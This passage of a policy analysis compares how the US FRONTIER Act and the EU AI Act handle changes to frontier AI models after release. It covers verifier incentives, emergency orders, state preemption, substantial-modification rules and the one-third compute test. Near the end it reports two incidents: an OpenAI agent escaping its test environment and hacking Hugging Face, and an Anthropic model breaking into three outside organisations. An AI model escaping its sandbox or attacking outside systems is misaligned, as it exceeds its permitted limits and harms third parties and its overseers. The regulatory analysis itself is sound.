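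The main weakness is that the developer picks its own IVO from the licensed list, which gives the IVO a reason to be lenient. Bank supervisors that depended on fees from the banks they oversaw had a similar incentive. The Act bars auditors who conduct the yearly audit of large developers from having a financial interest in the developer, or the developer in them, and bans payment that depends on the result. But it leaves conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. It also does not stop a developer from replacing an IVO that has become difficult, or require the new IVO to read its predecessor's files.

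The Act does give IVOs a strong incentive to be strict. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified fail to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. However, a model may fail years after the IVO has been paid. The Act also makes IVOs immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes a second reason to be careful.

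Section 5(h) may be the best protection against developers choosing a lenient IVO. It lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a finding or after a substantial modification. Because it refers to "a licensed IVO", the Under Secretary could apparently send a different IVO from the one the developer chose. Doing this to a few randomly selected developers each year would discourage shopping for a lenient IVO at modest cost. Assigning IVOs at random and paying them from a levy would be a stronger protection, but would probably need an amendment.

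### Emergency orders under section 8

Section 8 lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order can apply to particular users, uses or means of access, or last only until certain safeguards are in place. Officials could therefore block M's security work and its browser without cutting off the hospital's access.

The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Unless the danger is too urgent, the developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order is issued. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must justify the order and decide the case within 30 days of the request. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on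 current facts. Together, a provisional order and one final order can keep M out of service for up to 135 days.

No court can review a provisional order before the final order is issued, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. Forty-five days is a long time for a company to lose its main product without a court hearing. The administrative hearing helps, but the official running it may work for the person who issued the order. A court hearing within two weeks would protect the developer better.

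The orders reach much further than the Act's reporting rules. They bind the developer's affiliates, successors and assigns, so selling M to a new company would not end an order. Unless an order provides otherwise, it also covers versions made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the model, and later models trained in substantial part on the model's outputs, such as a smaller model distilled from M.

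However, even if the order covers a modified model, it does not bind someone who downloaded M's weights before the order and has no connection with the developer.

Each order must describe what creates the risk, what would end the order and, if a remedy exists, what the developer should correct. Such a rule would have improved the export-control order of June 2026. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can carry up to ten years in prison.

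Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This should make orders more predictable, but officials could still use export controls if they gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign government. If Congress later created an approval scheme, a power to revoke approvals because of such a risk would be valid only if the new law expressly referred to section 8.

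### The three state laws and federal preemption

California already requires much of what the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules require, and New York and Illinois soon will. California's S.B. 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's S.B. 315 should also take effect on 1 January 2027, the default date in Illinois for bills that pass by the end of May.

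Many details in this table come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), which compared the state laws with the June draft.

| | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a new or substantially modified model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Normal deadline for reporting a safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
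| Ownership filing by large developers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit of large developers | No | No | Yes | Yes, plus an IVO for very large ones |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation per day |

None of the three makes a developer wait for approval of a change. They also largely leave developers to decide what "substantially" means. California's law requires a report on "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" but doesn't define the phrase, and it requires large developers to explain how they apply it. New York's law lets officials write rules, so the state could develop a clearer test.

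California's wording is vague, but it refers to a modified *model*, which easily includes M after retraining. The federal definition in section 2(20) is weaker on this point because it refers to a change in how the developer deploys the model. If the federal rule replaced California's, developers would get more examples of what to report but could have a better excuse for not reporting a gain in the model's ability.

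Section 9 would probably cause that replacement. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists all three state laws as examples of the clause's targets. But California could argue that the word "new" lets its existing duties continue. If Congress wants to displace those duties, it should delete the word; otherwise, it should name the laws it means to keep.

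The clause also covers any state requirement to get approval before a release if it concerns catastrophic risk. A state therefore could not create its own permit scheme for frontier models, even though the Act doesn't create a federal one. The June draft would have limited preemption to three years, but the July text has no end date.

There is a reasonable case for a single national rule, since a model released in California is immediately available in Illinois, and writing three versions of the same report adds little safety. Under the July text, however, preemption appears to begin on the day of enactment, while large developers have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. If section 9 displaces the state laws, there could be a year in which neither the states nor the federal government can enforce a framework. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until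 its federal replacement begins.

States would keep some powers that are useful against drift into new uses. They could still regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, provided they impose no duties on developers over training, testing or release. For example, a state could forbid its hospitals from using doses recommended by an unreviewed chatbot. State attorneys general could also choose to receive federal reports and sue developers under the Act.

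### Dean Ball's draft and the downstream developer

It is unclear who would be responsible for M after a rival bought its weights. A frontier developer is someone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, so a rival that only runs M would not have to report on it unless the rival had trained another frontier model. If the rival fine-tunes M, its duties depend on whether it must count the original 3×10^26 operations, which another company performed, as its own, and section 2(12) can be read either way.

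Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had advised the White House on AI, drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball 2025). The bill would make anyone who fine-tunes a model, or otherwise substantially modifies its weights, the developer of the resulting version, much as the 2024 Senate bill would have done. This puts responsibility on the person who knows what changed, but a hospital that fine-tuned a model on its own letters would become an AI developer.

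In practice, the hospital would seldom have many duties, because the draft's safety-framework requirements apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in 36 months. A small company that turned M into a tutor designed primarily for children would have to publish a document describing the tutor's intended behaviour, but would not have to publish anything about catastrophic risk. Ball's rule therefore identifies a responsible person without ensuring that anyone checks the modified model. A rule based on the danger of the new version would address this problem better than one based on spending.

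Some of Ball's other provisions would improve the FRONTIER Act. Ball would require developers that have to publish a behaviour document to update it before any material change in features or intended use, and to keep a public archive of old versions with a list of changes. Officials could use the archive to track drift over several years. Ball also classes a model's first crossing of a dangerous-capability threshold as a critical safety incident, even if no harm has occurred. The FRONTIER Act's definition of an incident covers stolen weights, actual harm, loss of control and some kinds of deception, but not a newly discovered capability.

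Ball's definition of an affiliate is also sounder. It includes companies that control each other "directly or indirectly", whereas the FRONTIER Act refers only to control through an intermediary. The Act adds affiliates' revenue and spending together to determine a developer's tier, so if a wealthy company bought M's developer, the developer might have to hire an IVO within 90 days. But read literally, the July text leaves out a buyer that holds the shares directly, which is surely a drafting mistake.

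### Model M's changes under the July text

The table compares what happens if M's developer is in the lowest tier with the extra duties it would have in the higher ones.

| Change to Model M | Lowest tier | Extra duties in higher tiers |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital starts using it for doses | None | None, unless a catastrophic risk arises |
| The developer retrains it five times | A report for each version that counts as new or substantially modified | Very large: a supplemental IVO report if an earlier finding fails |
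| The developer adds an overnight browser | A report by launch, if the change needs a risk assessment | Very large: officials can order an extra assessment |
| The developer weakens its misuse filter | Probably none | Large: a justification within 30 days, if the change to its framework is significant |
| An investor buys the company | None | Large: a renewed statement by the date of the sale |
| A rival buys the weights | A report may be due, because the rival gets a new kind of access | Large: a renewed statement, which need not name the rival |
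| The developer releases the weights | A report by the release date, if the release needs a risk assessment | Very large: an IVO may have to reopen its findings |
| A customer discovers an old ability | None, unless it leads to a reportable incident | Very large: a supplemental IVO report if an earlier finding fails |

The difference between the columns is hard to justify by risk. M has the same abilities however much its developer earns, and a small company may have fewer people watching for misuse. Licensing rules could let several small developers share one IVO, or the Act could require an assessment for any model that crosses a danger threshold. Either change would add costs only for small companies whose models have become dangerous.

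### Answers to the seven questions

1. **Is the baseline written down?** Only in part. The developer publishes M's intended use and restrictions, but a fingerprint of the weights and a list of permissions would have to come from regulations or an amendment.

2. **Who decides that a change is large enough?** The developer decides first, within criteria set by the Commerce Department. For very large developers, an IVO or the Under Secretary can take a different view later.

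3. **Must the holder wait for an answer?** No. This lets a developer release security fixes immediately, but it gives a risky new feature exactly the same freedom.

4. **Do small changes add up?** The Act adds up computing, though only to decide whether it covers a model. An IVO applies the same test each time, whatever the previous version was like, so five small updates can't avoid it just by being small. In the lower tiers, nobody has to add them up.

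5. **What happens on a sale?** Large developers notify the government by the day of the sale. Nobody vets the buyer.

6. **Can the applicant choose its reviewer?** A very large developer can choose any licensed IVO that will take it. Large developers also choose their yearly auditor, which doesn't need a licence.

7. **Who can detect and stop an unapproved change?** There is no approval to breach, but IVOs can detect a dangerous change and the Commerce Secretary can stop one that creates an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone, including an employee, can confidentially report a critical safety incident. However, the July text leaves out the June draft's protection against retaliation for employees who report violations. California and Illinois have their own protections, which section 9 doesn't appear to displace, so an engineer who reported a hidden change to M might be safer in San Francisco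 or Chicago than in Seattle.

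## Change rules in the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, though parts of it do not apply yet. It has one set of rules for AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and medicine, and another for general-purpose models. A high-risk system must pass an assessment before it goes on sale, and the company responsible must repeat the assessment after some changes. A general-purpose model needs no permit, but its developer has duties throughout the model's lifetime. Model M could fall under both sets of rules, because it is a general-purpose model and the hospital uses it to suggest doses.

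### High-risk systems and substantial modifications

A system's provider is usually the company that developed it and sells it under its own name. The provider of a high-risk system must show that the system meets requirements such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. This conformity assessment covers the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online copy of the Act, providers assess their own systems for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and education. For medical devices, providers follow the procedures in medical device law, which often requires an outside assessor.

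Point 23 of the European Commission's *Article 3* defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system reaches the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose that the provider assessed. This definition avoids the circularity in the FRONTIER Act's because the requirements appear elsewhere in the AI Act. But a system can become much more capable and still meet every requirement, and the provider then has nothing to reassess.

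Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the current customer keeps using the system. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in its technical documents at the first assessment. This resembles an FDA change plan, except that a provider that assesses itself also approves its own plan.

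Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for a new assessment after any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system, whereas Article 3(23) requires an actual effect. Because the article is the binding text, a provider that expects its system to keep complying can argue that it doesn't need a new assessment.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, applies the definition to a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the vendor did not anticipate it. It considers four smaller changes unclear, and the table gives the most natural reading of each.

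| Change to the hiring system | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses it for every job it advertises | Probably, because the vendor assessed it only for entry-level jobs |
| The retailer retrains it on the past year's applications | Not if the vendor planned for this; otherwise it depends on whether results for some groups get worse |
| The retailer lowers the cut-off for the shortlist in the vendor's own settings | Probably not, because the vendor should have assessed the range of settings it offers |
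| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one | Probably, unless the vendor planned for it, because accuracy changes significantly |

CERRE calls the breadth of a vendor's first assessment a strategic choice, because a broad assessment leaves fewer later changes to reassess. The temptation to write broadly is the same as with the vague baseline in licence shopping, and it is stronger when the vendor is its own reviewer. However, the vendor has to show that the system works for everything the assessment covers.

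The definition of substantial modification also applies to one system at a time. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The vendor of the first program retrains it under a plan declared in advance, making it more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm program now receives estimates unlike those its vendor tested it on, so it may perform worse although nobody has changed it. Neither vendor has made a substantial modification. A change plan should therefore require the vendor to warn customers who connect its system to others, and the hospital should test the connected systems together.

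### When a customer takes on the provider's duties

Under Article 25, another company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk. The last rule is the Act's main way of dealing with drift into new uses, and it can apply even if nobody alters the software. In an example from CERRE, a company that sends CVs to a general-purpose chat system and gets back a ranked shortlist becomes the provider of a high-risk hiring system.

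If the hospital builds a dosing tool on M, it is probably in the same position. It is harder to say what happens if doctors just type questions about doses into M's ordinary chat window. CERRE raises the same problem using the example of HR staff who use a general assistant to summarise CVs and sometimes to compare candidates. If occasional use like this were enough, thousands of ordinary customers would become providers of high-risk systems. A sensible criterion would be whether the organisation has made the model a regular part of how it makes such decisions, because it can then reasonably be expected to test the model for that purpose.

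The rule is hard to apply to AI agents. Suppose a company asks M to find savings in its budget and gives it access to personnel files, and M ranks the staff for redundancy as one step in the task. Evaluating workers is a high-risk use, but nobody chose that use for M. CERRE notes that Article 25 is not well suited to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour. CERRE also notes that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no baseline to compare them with.

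The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 package of amendments, gave these new providers more help. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the original provider must give the new one technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. M's developer could include that restriction in its terms, and the hospital would then have to prove that the doses are safe without the developer's help.

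The hospital would still have some protection. A separate rule, which has no such opt-out, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model inside it to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. M's developer could refuse to supply the hospital, which would at least stop the unreviewed use.

### One model throughout its life

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, once its training exceeds 10^25 operations. M's training used 30 times that many. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that M will cross the threshold, then test M, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

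These duties raise the question of when an updated model becomes a new one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general abilities, and includes everything the developer later does to it. M's five updates therefore all produce versions of one model. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission says it will base enforcement on them.

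This rule would be dangerous in an approval scheme, where M's developer could double M's training to 6×10^26 operations and still rely on the original approval. It does less harm under the AI Act, because the duty to assess risks is continuous and the developer cannot avoid it by calling an update minor. An unwelcome side effect is that a powerful update released in 2026 can share an old model's grace period. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, and the guidelines apply this deadline to such models "throughout their entire lifecycle".

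One Commission decision works a little like an approval. A developer over the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. The developer cannot win this argument by pointing to its safeguards, a wise rule because safeguards are often easy to remove.

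### The one-third test

Different rules apply when somebody else modifies the model. Under the guidelines, this downstream modifier becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the test uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

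| Original model | What the modifier knows | Modifier becomes the provider above |
|---|---|---|
| Model M | 3×10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Model M | Only that it has systemic risk | About 3.3×10^24 |
| A small general-purpose model | 6×10^23 operations | 2×10^23 |
| A small general-purpose model | Nothing about its training | About 3.3×10^22 |

For M, the limit is 30 times lower when its training compute is unknown. A company that fine-tunes M with 5×10^24 operations is a provider if M's developer keeps the training figure secret, but not if the developer publishes it. M's developer could easily spare its customers a good deal of regulation by publishing the figure. The rule therefore gives developers a good incentive to be open, but it is an odd way to sort models by risk because the modified model is the same in both cases.

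A modifier above the limit takes on all the duties for a model with systemic risk, including notifying the Commission. A company could avoid all of these duties by staying just below the limit and still add 9×10^25 operations to M, nine times the amount that leads the Act to presume systemic risk in a new model. Three companies could do this in turn and nearly double M's training compute without any of them becoming a provider.

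Changes that take little computation fall below the limits by a much wider margin. The *s1* distillation experiment used 16 chips for 26 minutes, or at most about 2.5×10^19 operations, which is less than a thousandth of the lowest limit in the table. The guidelines also exclude the computation used to train a stronger model from which the developer's model learned. Scaffolding involves no training, so the software that greatly raised GPT-5.6 Sol's puzzle-game score would not count towards the limit.

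The Commission chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more computation, so those modifying larger models would reach a fixed limit sooner. A relative limit is fairer to them, but the danger of a modification does not grow in proportion to the computation it uses. Removing a model's refusals, for example, might take a tiny fraction of the computation used in its original training. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications currently meet the test and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

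The guidelines leave two ways to deal with small but dangerous changes. First, the compute threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that a modification that used little compute significantly changed the systemic risk. Second, the original model's developer remains responsible for assessing what others might foreseeably do to the model. If customers fine-tune it on the developer's own servers, the guidelines suggest that the developer may count as the one who modified it, because it controls the weights. Holding the developer responsible works reasonably well for a hosted model. Once the weights are public, however, the developer can foresee that someone will remove the safeguards but can do little about it.

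### Alternatives to counting computation

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) argue in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that downstream developers who modify a model can improve its capabilities or weaken its safety features, and so defeat rules aimed only at the original developer. But these downstream developers are numerous and varied, and regulating them all could be impractical and discourage useful work. The paper recommends starting with voluntary guidance, along with rules that require the original developer to limit the risks of modification, for example by restricting which changes customers can make. Governments would then consider whether they also need direct rules for some downstream developers.

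That order makes sense for hosted models, where one company can screen thousands of customers' training data. For released weights, direct rules on the most capable modifiers may be needed sooner, because nobody upstream can restrict what modifiers do. Such rules could be enforced against a company with an office and customers, but not against an anonymous user.

Another approach is to measure what a modification did. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses comparing the two versions' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions. The two comparisons can give different results. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly both before and after a modification, but 25 answers that were right are now wrong and 25 that were wrong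 are now right. Its score is the same even though half its results have changed.

The study also considers indirect measures, such as the computation and data used in fine-tuning. The European Commission (2025) says that the research series that includes the study informed its guidelines, and it chose computation for its own test. A small company can estimate its computation from a cloud bill, while a behavioural comparison requires access to the original model and agreement on which questions to ask. The Commission could keep the one-third test for ordinary cases and add a short list of changes that count at any size, starting with the removal of safeguards against weapons and hacking, since a modifier usually knows when it has removed them.

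### What the Code of Practice requires after a change

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns the Act's broad duties into specific steps. Developers can comply with the Act in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), and Meta refused to sign the Code. According to the guidelines, developers outside the Code may get more requests for information, including about changes to their models.

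Before release, a signatory whose model has systemic risk gives a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. The report describes the model, its versions and expected uses, and explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable. It must also name foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. This makes the report a more useful baseline, because the developer must decide what would change its assessment before it has a new version to sell.

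The Code's safety and security chapter requires an update when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation no longer holds. Its examples cover most forms of drift:

- a material change in the model's abilities or behaviour, including through further training, new tools or more computation per answer
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems
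- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- new evidence that the earlier assessment was materially wrong, including better ways of testing

The last example would apply if a customer discovered that M, without any changes, can find serious flaws in banking software. Between full assessments, the developer must also run lighter tests at points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of time or additional training.

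If the developer makes a deliberate change that calls for an update, it must finish the new assessment and report before customers get the change. It then has five business days to send the updated report to the AI Office. M's developer could confirm its report on the overnight browser on Monday 1 March 2027, launch the browser that afternoon and send the report the following Monday. It could take up to 15 business days if the AI Office agrees that it is acting in good faith and it sends an interim report first. If grounds for an update arise without a deliberate change, then under the Code the developer need only make the update within a reasonable time.

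A developer must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already passed a full assessment. Each report update must include a list of changes, so officials can follow M's five updates even if each was small.

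The Code is much stronger than the FRONTIER Act on new tools and uses, and it requires the developer to assess a risky change before launch. But the developer decides whether a change is "material", and the AI Office doesn't have to approve anything. The chapter concentrates on weapons, hacking, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, so the hospital's dosing errors may not call for an update, though they could still lead to an incident report. The guidelines count a death that a model indirectly led to as a serious incident, and the Code gives the developer ten days to report such a death after learning of the model's involvement.

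### What applies in December 2026

The rules for models already apply, but the main rules for high-risk systems do not yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement covers Article 25. It does not cover Article 43, but providers have nothing to assess under that article until the high-risk requirements apply.

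Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until somebody makes "significant changes in their designs", although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, even if a change would make the system safer. Unlike "substantial modification", the phrase mentions only design. If the retailer bought its hiring system in 2027 and began using it for promotions in 2028, it could argue that it had changed only the system's purpose. The Commission should close this gap in its guidance on substantial modification, which it was still preparing in June.

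The AI Office has had its full powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, and have them restricted or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reported that more than 30 providers received requests about safety or copyright.

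Two incidents during the summer led the AI Office to request information from OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model had broken into three outside organisations. The AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). It asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. In September a Commission spokesman had said that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). There was no public sign of a recall or a fine by early December.

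Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers harm that a model causes inside the company that developed it, before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at pre-training, and the developer is expected to assess its risks from then on. This matters for scope drift because a model can gain abilities and do harm long before it is sold.

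The AI Office also depends heavily on what companies disclose. Brando Benifei, who had led work on the Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The Commission has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. National authorities, which will supervise most high-risk systems, are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point.

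### The seven questions on both tracks

The answers for high-risk systems are based on the rules that will apply from December 2027, and the answers for models hold for developers that have signed the Code.

| Question | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Is the baseline written down? | Yes, in technical documents tied to an intended purpose | Mostly, in the Model Report, though without a fingerprint of the weights |
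| Who decides that a change is large enough? | Usually the provider | The developer, though the AI Office can challenge it later |
| Must the holder wait for an answer? | Only where the law requires an outside assessor | No, but it must finish its own assessment first |
| Do small changes add up? | Unclear, because the definition considers each change separately | Yes for the developer's own updates; not for a chain of modifiers |
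| What happens on a sale? | No consent, but a company that rebrands the system becomes its provider | No consent, and no clear rule for a buyer of unmodified weights |
| Can the applicant choose its reviewer? | It usually reviews itself, and can otherwise choose any qualified assessor | It can choose its outside evaluators but not its supervisor |
| Who can detect and stop an unapproved change? | Mainly national authorities | The AI Office |

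The rule on sales is the weakest part of the model track. Suppose a rival buys M's weights and sells access under its own brand without retraining M. The Act defines a provider as a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. The rival did not develop M and used no computation to modify it, so it can argue that it isn't the provider. The original developer would then be responsible for a model it no longer controls. The Commission could fix this in its guidelines by treating the buyer as the provider from the day of the sale.

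The sale of a company can also change who supervises its AI systems. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been solely responsible for most systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model. If a model developer buys a start-up that sells a hiring tool built on its model, supervision of the tool moves from a national authority to the AI Office. It moves back if the developer later sells the start-up. The old supervisor should have to pass on its file each time, so that a company cannot escape an open complaint through a sale.
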